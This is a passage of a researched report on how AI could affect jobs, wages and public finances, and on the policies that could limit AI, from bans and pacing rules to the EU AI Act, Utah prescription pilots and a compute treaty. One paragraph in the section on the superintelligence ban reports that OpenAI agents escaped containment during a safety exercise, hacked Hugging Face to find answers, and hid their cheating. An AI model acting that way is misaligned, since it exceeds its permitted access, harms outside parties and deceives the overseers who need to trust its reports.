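Later evidence suggests that workers as a group can do well while those displaced suffer lasting losses. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reviews studies of people who lost their jobs to technology or trade. Ten years after mechanical switches replaced American telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. In the places that Chinese imports hit hardest in the 2000s, employment generally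 recovered, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs.

### Public finances under partial automation

Whether governments could afford to help depends on how AI changes taxes and spending. Dynan and colleagues compare four scenarios with projections by the Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's budget forecaster. In each scenario, they assume that Congress leaves tax and spending policy unchanged. Without the additional effects of AI, federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

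| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion | +16% | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | none | richest fifth | +16% | 126% of GDP |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | richest fifth | +16% | 126% of GDP |
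| Gains to capital, permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | capital owners in richest fifth | +35% | 126% of GDP |

Faster growth slows the rise in debt in every scenario but never stops it. Debt is lower when the rich receive all the gains, because they pay tax at higher rates. In the last scenario the economy grows much more, but debt ends up the same as in the two before it because all the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate an effective tax rate of 15% on capital income, compared with about 26% on the richest fifth's income in general. If the richest fifth received the same gains partly as pay, debt would be lower, at 81% of GDP.

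Even the modest improvement may not happen. In the scenario with shared gains, 30 of the 39 percentage points of debt reduction come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already being paid, for instance, rise only with prices, so retired people would fall further behind workers. Past Congresses have usually let much of the budget grow in line with GDP, and Dynan and colleagues warn that some of the projected savings might not occur.

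These scenarios are mild compared with Korinek and colleagues' extreme case for 2030. The harshest adds 35% to GDP over thirty years and raises unemployment by two percentage points, although another 4% of the population of working age or older leaves the labour force. The extreme case adds nearly as much to GDP by 2030 and raises unemployment by eight points. Over thirty years, a government could let many workers retire without replacing them and steer young people towards other careers. If the change took only four years, most of the adjustment would fall on mid-career workers.

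Existing American programmes suit neither pace very well. Unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a worker's former pay, up to a limit, for 26 weeks, but someone whose whole occupation is shrinking may need longer to retrain. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker accepts a lower-paid job. The United States offered it to some workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade, and studies found that it increased employment, but the programme has been closed to newly displaced workers since 2022.

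Dynan and colleagues suggest that if jobs were permanently scarce, the government could employ people to care for children and the elderly, work that needs little equipment and that many families cannot afford to pay for. A universal basic income of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

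Taxing capital more heavily would raise money from the people who gained most, but investors could move their capital abroad and might save less. Dynan and colleagues also consider a public fund that owns shares in companies. A later Congress could reverse a tax increase with a narrow majority, but would face larger legal and political obstacles to selling or giving away the fund's shares. This difference could matter a lot in the last scenario, where capital owners would have gained political influence as well as income.

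## Human work when machines can do every task

In most of the models described so far, people keep some work because machines cannot do it. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, instead supposes that machines can do every kind of work and asks what people would then do and earn. If many people would still have paid jobs, premise 3 is false even in the case most favourable to it, and mass automation does not follow from machines being able to do all work.

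### Turning compute into work

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute, the calculating capacity of chips and data centres, into any kind of useful work. For each kind of work,

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *X* is the amount of work done, *L* the human labour and *Q* the compute that go into it, and *α* the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. AGI has arrived once *α* is finite for every kind of work. It may still be enormous, so AGI makes it possible to automate everything but not necessarily worthwhile. For physical work, *Q* also includes energy.

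The assumption that machines can do every task is most doubtful for work that relies on social interaction, such as therapy. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, and gives the example of an AI that perfectly imitates the best therapists, knows the patient thoroughly and never gets tired. Such an AI might cost too much to be practical, but few patients would turn it down just because it was not a person.

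Restrepo also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. The world's computers could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007, and can now do about 10²¹. One estimate of the long-run maximum is 10⁵⁴.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work, or its value, also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, moving goods, advancing science and keeping order. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples, but stresses that which work is supplementary depends on what people in the future want.

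Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that only people produced energy. The number of people is limited, so as compute grew, everything else would become plentiful while energy did not. Either the economy would stop growing, even though it had machines that could produce more energy, or energy would become so valuable that using machines to produce it would be profitable.

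If hotel reception is supplementary, it never becomes valuable enough to trigger this process. Plenty of people can do it, their wages are modest, and the compute that could replace them earns more elsewhere. People may therefore keep doing the job permanently, even though a machine could do it. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as Restrepo's prediction for most human work, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" and does not estimate how much of today's work is supplementary.

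### Why the labour share tends to zero

Once machines can do all bottleneck work and have enough compute for it, a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *H* the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and *A* the output from each unit of compute. A worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replace him or her in whichever task would take the most. People in supplementary jobs that machines have left alone earn less than their replacement cost, because otherwise an employer would replace them. Such jobs can be stable, but their pay cannot keep rising with the economy.

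The labour share is therefore at most *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which shrinks as compute grows. Suppose there are 100 workers, one unit of compute can replace one worker, *A* is 1, and compute starts at 50 units and doubles every two years.

| Year | Compute | People employed | Pay per person | Total output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 150 | 67% |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 300 | 33% |
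| 10 | 1,600 | 100 | 1 | 1,700 | 6% |
| 20 | 51,200 | 100 | 1 | 51,300 | 0.2% |

Nobody in this example loses a job or takes a pay cut, but the labour share collapses because the rest of the economy grows while wages stay flat. The contrast could be far larger on a realistic scale. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one human brain. (Lichtenberg mistakenly gives the higher figure for all brains combined.) Ten billion people at the top of that range would total 10²⁸, a negligible fraction of 10⁵⁴.

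The table shows full employment because Restrepo assumes that everyone works at whatever wage the market sets. The model therefore cannot predict how many people would accept that wage or how long they would look for a job.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. In a competitive market, moving them could not raise total output, so they must already contribute at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. The argument applies only to workers' total earnings, so particular workers can still lose.

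### Gradual and abrupt transitions

How workers reach this state depends on what is in short supply. If compute is scarce, people can keep a job for some time after AI becomes able to do it, until there is enough compute to make the switch worthwhile. Machines take over the least demanding tasks first, and workers gradually move to others. Total wages rise throughout, although pay in a given occupation can fall for a while. Restrepo adds in the slides *We Wont Be Missed* that a few very valuable uses, such as science, might absorb so much compute that AI stays out of the rest of the economy.

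If compute is plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms automate a task as soon as a program can do it. Employment in that task drops at once, and wages can jump in either direction. Meanwhile, workers who can do tasks that machines cannot yet do may earn a large premium because they are scarce. They lose that premium all at once when a program can do the last of their tasks, because they have no other tasks to move to.

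Lichtenberg compares this with the current boom for American electricians, some of whom earn $260,000 a year building data centres. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a construction boom would raise electricians' pay whether or not AI threatened anyone else's job.

### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) begin with the definition of AGI, doubting that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They also show that even if such work stayed human, output could still grow without limit, provided that AI did enough tasks and the remaining human tasks did not become ever more valuable.

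If people spent a constant fraction of their growing incomes on human sport, athletes' total pay would keep up with the economy and the labour share would not fall to zero. Restrepo answers in his slides that human performers would have to compete with AI-made entertainment, and that even if people valued an art infinitely, only a few workers would earn growing wages from it.

Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns, under which doubling both people and compute doubles output. Rare earth minerals or other materials might run short. Restrepo's equation combines what the economy produces with how much people value it, and the assumption is even weaker for value. People have enough of some goods, want others because few can have them, and spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Some may want to work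 for its own sake.

Thompson and colleagues are less confident than Restrepo that workers would gain. The argument about a zone without AI compares complete automation with no automation at all, but today's workers already earn more because they use computers. Complete automation could therefore leave them better off than in a world without computers but worse off than they are now. Autor and Thompson found that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Thompson and colleagues add that pay might stop following productivity if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

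Their last objection concerns the supply of compute. The quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms can compensate. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. But algorithms have limits too. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks that computer vision could already do.

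AI has become much cheaper since then, and a study of vision systems may have little relevance to language models. But if the objection holds for even part of the economy, people could keep their jobs long after machines became able to do them, because the machines would cost more.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists expect people to keep working because of comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in the work it gives up least to do.

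Suppose that in an hour an AI with a robot body can either write ten reports or clean five rooms, while a person can write one report or clean two rooms. The AI gives up two reports for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only half a report, so the person should clean. Two clean rooms save the AI 24 minutes, in which it can write four more reports. If a report sells for ten cents, an hour of the person's cleaning is worth up to 40 cents.

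Comparative advantage thus gives a reason to hire the person, but at no more than 40 cents an hour, or about $800 for a year of full-time work. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* defends the argument from comparative advantage but accepts that the principle guarantees only work, not enough pay to buy food. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which are still used for entertainment but are far fewer than before the car.

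Even the 40 cents depends on two conditions. The AI's time must be scarce, because otherwise saving 24 minutes of it is worth nothing. Hiring the person must also cost less than the work is worth. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggests that future production may be organised around machines that think thousands of times faster than people. A person might then slow down or spoil the whole process, in which case nobody would offer the job at any wage.

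Restrepo's model also differs from the textbook case, where each side specialises completely. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, growing compute would keep increasing the output of bread but not of wine, so AI would end up making both. Ricardo's reasoning allows this when one trading partner is much larger than the other. The larger partner then sets the prices, as AI sets the price of human work in Restrepo's model.

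Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, who also co-wrote the Mechanize essay on automation, explains how wages could fall too low to live on. AGI acts like a huge increase in the number of workers. As in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can then fall because capital grows too slowly or because a resource such as land cannot grow at all. With land in fixed supply, output is

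*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ

where *A* is now the level of technology, *L* is labour (human and machine), *K* is capital and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. Suppose that land's exponent, *c*, is 0.1 and that AGI multiplies labour and capital by 100. Wages then change by a factor of 100^(−0.1), a fall of 37%. Multiplying labour and capital by a million would cut wages by three quarters.

Better technology can offset this. In the example with 100 times as much labour and capital, *A* would have to rise by 58% to do so. Barnett expects rapid invention to keep wages up for a while but thinks physical limits will eventually slow invention. Before AGI, wages could not stay below what a worker needs to survive, because the workforce would shrink. Once machines can do the same work, the lower limit on wages is the cost of running a machine, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

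Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. These guesses do not come from the equation. They also cover only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, public benefits or charity.

Restrepo concedes that scarce land or energy would undermine the argument about a zone without AI, since the zone would have to compete for them. But Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both, and shows that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. Wages alone could still fall, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

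### Work that people value because a person does it

Wages that rest on comparative advantage depend on the cost of machines, but a customer who specifically wants a person will not accept a cheaper machine. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls the part of the economy that serves such customers the relational sector. Imas includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff as well as artists, and counts nearly 50 million American jobs in the industries concerned. That figure is an upper limit, because much of the work in those industries, such as doctors filling in insurance forms, is not relational.

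Imas expects the sector to grow as AI makes other goods cheap. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. If everyone became richer, spending might shift toward these categories. Imas claims only that the labour share would remain substantial, not that it would hold steady.

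Experiments on what buyers will pay give mixed support:

- Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid on art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-made one by 21%.
- Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found that listeners preferred AI-made songs to human ones. Telling them that AI had made a song reduced what they would pay for it, mainly among pop listeners.
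- Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of the same AI-written story and told only half of them that AI had written it. Those who knew rated it lower but would give up just as much money and time to read the ending. This was true even of the people who said that they would pay more for human writing.
- Buyers offered glasses at equal prices preferred machine-made lenses but human-made frames, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?*.

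The results suggest that buyers value human involvement most in things that are personal or express something about the owner. They also show that people's stated preferences are a poor predictor of what they will pay. With taxis, people may even prefer the machine. SlashGear's *Here's How Much A Waymo Ride Will Cost You* reports that 70% of surveyed riders who had tried Waymo preferred it to a car with a driver, although it cost nearly $9.50 more than Uber at peak times. However, people who choose to try a driverless taxi are probably keener on the idea than most.

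None of these experiments tested care, where most of the jobs are. Imas told Patel that the necessary data do not exist. Researchers would have to vary whether a person or a machine performs each part of a service, such as delivering a diagnosis, and measure how much more patients would pay for a doctor to do it.

There is no comparable evidence about representation either. People may want a human to argue their case in court or speak for them in parliament, however capable machines become. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Patel that trusting only humans as judges, jurors and legislators is probably a passing phase, because more efficient political systems run by AI would outcompete the others. Laws that reserve such jobs for people could prolong this phase, regardless of what individual clients prefer.

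Trammell examines the long run in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), beginning with an example in which human work does remarkably well. A consumer's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can, but each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before. If *L* stays at 1 while *K* rises from 1 to 5 and then to 10, the share of spending that goes to people rises from 9% to 52% and then to 99%. Even a mild taste for human services can therefore keep the labour share high once people have all the machine-made goods they want.

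Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero, because inventors keep creating new machine-made goods and people may never have all the ones they want. In the interview, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that wealthy people would tire of horses, yoghurt and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and the share of spending that goes to singers stayed negligible. Today the wages of everyone in American arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

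People also have limited time, so they might decline a free ticket to a concert performed by humans if they could spend the evening on better machine-made entertainment. Spending on other things, such as military equipment that is useful only if a rival has less of it, might never reach a limit.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, because teaching and care are far larger. But spending by rich households today cannot show what people would choose after decades of new inventions, because those households can choose only among the goods that exist now.

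### How to measure mass automation

There are at least three ways to measure how far machines have replaced people: the share of today's work that machines do, the amount of paid work that people still have, and the share of income that workers earn. In the same world, one measure can show a lot of replacement while another shows little.

| World | Today's work done by machines | Paid human work | Labour share | Mass automation? |
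|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep their present jobs while compute grows enormously | little | about as much as now | near zero | no |
| Displaced workers all find new jobs in human services | nearly all | about as much as now | substantial | no |
| A few star performers earn fortunes and others have no work | nearly all | very little | substantial | yes |
| Machines do everything and people live on dividends | nearly all | very little | near zero | yes |

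The last column follows from the definition of mass automation, which counts new jobs as well as lost ones. Hours of paid human work are therefore the best single measure. Counting employed people is less reliable, because someone who works one hour a week would count as much as someone who works forty. The labour share measures who receives the income rather than how much people work.

Hours of paid work are also an imperfect measure because they leave out wages. If everyone had a job cleaning rooms for 40 cents an hour, this would not count as mass automation, even though nobody could live on the wages. Any claim that people would keep their jobs should therefore include an estimate of what those jobs would pay.

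In the world in the table's first row, AI has transformed the economy and people still go to work. This is an intermediate scenario, but it does not fit partial automation either, because people's work no longer matters much to output or income. Restrepo's title describes these workers' position. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in that world output would hardly change.

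## Limits on AI that governments keep in force

In Restrepo's model, people keep some jobs because the compute that could replace them earns more elsewhere. People might also keep jobs because the law forbids employers from replacing them with machines. AI might then write software, design drugs and run warehouses, while licensed doctors prescribe the drugs, human judges sentence offenders and a regulator decides which new AI systems companies can train. This would be partial automation under persistent governance. It can happen only if premise 4, that no government limit holds AI back for long, is false.

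Reserving work for people would keep wages up generally only if that work made up a large part of the economy. Doctors, police officers and judges together hold only about 1% of American jobs. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse once machines do more than about 82% of tasks, given today's ratio of capital to labour. Laws that reserved much less than 18% of tasks would therefore protect only those who already held the reserved jobs, and only if licensing rules kept everyone else out.

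Governments can limit what companies build, how fast they build it, or what people use it for, and each kind of limit has different consequences for the three-outcome claim. A ban on building that kept AI from transforming society would lead to one of the three outcomes, no transformative AI. A limit on pace postpones whatever is coming, so any intermediate scenario it creates lasts only as long as the delay. Under a limit on use, people would go on doing work that machines could do.

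### Bans and ceilings on the strongest systems

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator writes safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The bill has not become law.

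The ban that Sanders and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would apply to every person and organisation. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor the most advanced systems at all stages, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, much as they would for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

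The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This threshold is so far below the usual one for superintelligence that some systems already on sale arguably meet it. The ban would also cover much of the AI that would pass Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test, so strict enforcement might lead to no transformative AI rather than an intermediate outcome.

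A definition based on abilities is also hard to enforce in advance. Inspectors can count a company's chips before it trains a model, but they can test the model's abilities only once it exists. The tests are also risky. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their cheating.

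On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. A ceiling that can rise this way could permit AI that transforms the economy, so it would fit an intermediate scenario better than the bill does. But regulators would need an agreed way to measure how far an AI exceeds people, which is difficult because the same AI may do a month of mathematics in an hour and handle a difficult customer badly.

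Governments could also restrict the resources AI developers need. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Breaches would be easy to spot because of a large data centre's size and enormous electricity supply. However, companies could still train better models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad.

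To become law, these bills would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Democrats pass. Even if one of the bills became law, a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary majority and the president's signature.

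### Tests and waiting periods between generations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law that would require frontier AI companies to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators to their offices. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and moderate the whole industry's pace.

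Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they might notice a breach that a company does not report. If the risk were unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, its use inside the company or even its training. The limits would cover more than products because a company might do the most dangerous work with a model it never sells.

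A company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent a rapid sequence in which each model builds the next before people understand what has changed.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, which favours an early pause. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

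That last assumption matters because Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them significant by itself. To detect a breach, evaluators would also have to know which model had written each piece of code or designed each experiment, so the laboratory would have to keep reliable records for them to check.

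Anthropic has adopted some limits voluntarily. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, this delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continued, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. A 14-day wait after each model, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic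 is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

Amodei accepts that voluntary limits are not enough, because one company that ignored them could put everyone at risk. Companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen note that no new laws had followed by the beginning of December.

#### Who pays for the tests

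David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to benefit the industry they regulate. He argues, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that tests and evaluators are fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb. A $10 million compliance bill would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but all of it for a start-up that takes in $10 million. Sacks adds that the plan could not work for the many small models that businesses customise.

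The objection is weaker if the law covers only frontier companies, as Amodei proposes. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, so regulators would have to choose between burdening small developers and leaving some dangerous systems outside the law.

Another question is whether the companies should design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest is a reason to have people outside the laboratories choose the tests and the length of the wait, but it does not show that outside tests would fail. Amodei also opposes using the law to shield companies from lawsuits. He argues, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,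 that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas and that a company which complies with them should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes.

#### Powers that governments already have

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Any company that places such a model on the EU market must comply, wherever it is based. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

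The European Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, either through the model's ordinary interface or by examining its source code. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, though losing access to the European market could cost it much more.

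The Act does not impose a waiting period between generations of models. Its main weakness is that it applies to models on the market and exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. A company that used its strongest model only to design the next one could argue that the Commission had no authority over that model. Amodei's plan would close this gap in the United States by covering training and internal use.

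Governments can also act abruptly. In June 2026, the United States government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). The episode is evidence that a government can stop the sale of leading models, but much weaker evidence that it would keep such a restriction for years.

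### Licences and human sign-off in Utah

Utah already limited what AI could do by requiring a licensed human to prescribe. In its prescription pilots, the state suspends parts of that rule for one company and one product at a time. In October it added three pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These could eventually lead to AI providing treatment without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026).

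The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a twelve-month contract for Nolla Health's acne service, and covers only the services in the company's proposal. The state's licensing division suspends the rules that the contract names, but all other laws still apply. Nolla must submit its terms of service to the state before it starts, and cannot use them to escape liability for harm.

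The state checks compliance through monthly reports and audits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an AI tool normally starts with a clinician reviewing each decision and must reach a set rate of agreement before it moves to lighter monitoring. The state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rule applies again. A company that breaks the law can still face civil and criminal penalties.

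In Doctronic's refill pilot, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs. After that, physicians check about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. These checks should reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious error in one renewal in 1,000, it would have a 78% chance of making none in the first 250 (0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). Each later error would have only about a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the state also depends on pharmacists, patients and lawsuits to reveal problems.

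Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected in a letter to the state that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A licensed physician's name still appears on every prescription, but in the later stages that physician may have approved only the procedure the AI follows, without seeing the patient's case. The law can thus still reserve a job for people after a machine has taken over most of the work, and a count of licensed prescribers would not show the change.

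The state has tightened the rules of the Doctronic pilot while allowing it to continue. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later required 250 in each drug group and removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the approved list. Hooper Lundy reports that the state refused the medical board's request to suspend the pilot, finding that the system was operating safely.

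An agreement can run for twelve months and be extended at most twice, by a year each time, so within three years Utah must either change the rule or let it apply to the company again. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it runs pilots mainly to gather evidence on whether to update rules. If AI keeps performing well, this process will probably open more and more work to it. That would be a reasonable way to regulate medicine, but it would preserve human work only where people remained better than machines or where legislators wanted to preserve it for another reason.

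### A treaty and its inspectors

Competition from other countries can undermine national limits on building AI and on the pace of its development. Amodei would keep China behind by controlling chip exports, restricting remote access to data centres and better protecting models from theft, while also seeking to coordinate with China on safety. Lifland thinks this would not gain enough time, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development and the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

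One draft treaty Lifland refers to is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor runs above 10²². Further training of existing models would face a stricter limit of 10²³. People could keep using today's AI.

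Governments would have to register, and house in a facility open to inspection, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which AI companies have used in very large numbers. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. A group small enough to go unregistered therefore could not exceed the limit quickly.

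Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few factories can make advanced ones. At registered sites, they could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the chips had been doing it. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. To enforce that ban, the coalition would rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. If a country breached the treaty, the others could escalate from economic pressure to disabling the facilities involved.

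How hard it is to hide a training run depends on its size. The table's figures are based on H100 chips running for six months at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the power for the server and cooling.

| Calculations | Chips needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 160 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | about 1,600 | 2 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | about 160,000 | 220 megawatts |

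A run at the last of these sizes would need as much power as a city, and satellites could probably find it. A run ten times over the treaty's limit would use only about as much as 2,000 American homes and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building, so electricity use alone would not expose every breach. Inspectors would also need a nearly complete record of where the chips were, including those sold before the treaty began, and even a few thousand missing chips would be a serious problem.

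### The growth that restraint gives up

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates what societies would give up by using AI only as an assistant. In its Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never fully replaces them. In its Agent World, AI can do their jobs autonomously, and its owners can make as many copies as their computing power allows. The study simulates both worlds from 2025 to 2045 under many assumptions.

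On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster. The median difference is 2.6 points, as a few simulations with explosive growth pull up the average. Both figures assume that developers have made autonomous AI safe and that society adopts it without large transition costs. Sytsma describes the results as an upper bound on the possible gains, not a forecast.

The next table shows how much larger an unrestrained economy would be than a restrained one growing by 2% a year, if the gap between their growth rates stayed the same every year.

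| Years | Gap of 2.6 points | Gap of 3.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% larger | 3.7% larger |
| 5 | 13% larger | 20% larger |
| 10 | 29% larger | 44% larger |
| 20 | 65% larger | 108% larger |

After 20 years, the average gap of 3.8 points would make the unrestrained economy a little more than twice as large as the restrained one. Sytsma gives a higher average ratio, stated in different places as three, 3.6 and nearly four. Compounding can explain the difference. If the gap were zero in half of all simulations and 7.6 points in the other half, the average gap would still be 3.8 points, but the average ratio after 20 years would be about 2.6. The largest gains come from a minority of cases, so the typical loss from restraint is well below the average loss.

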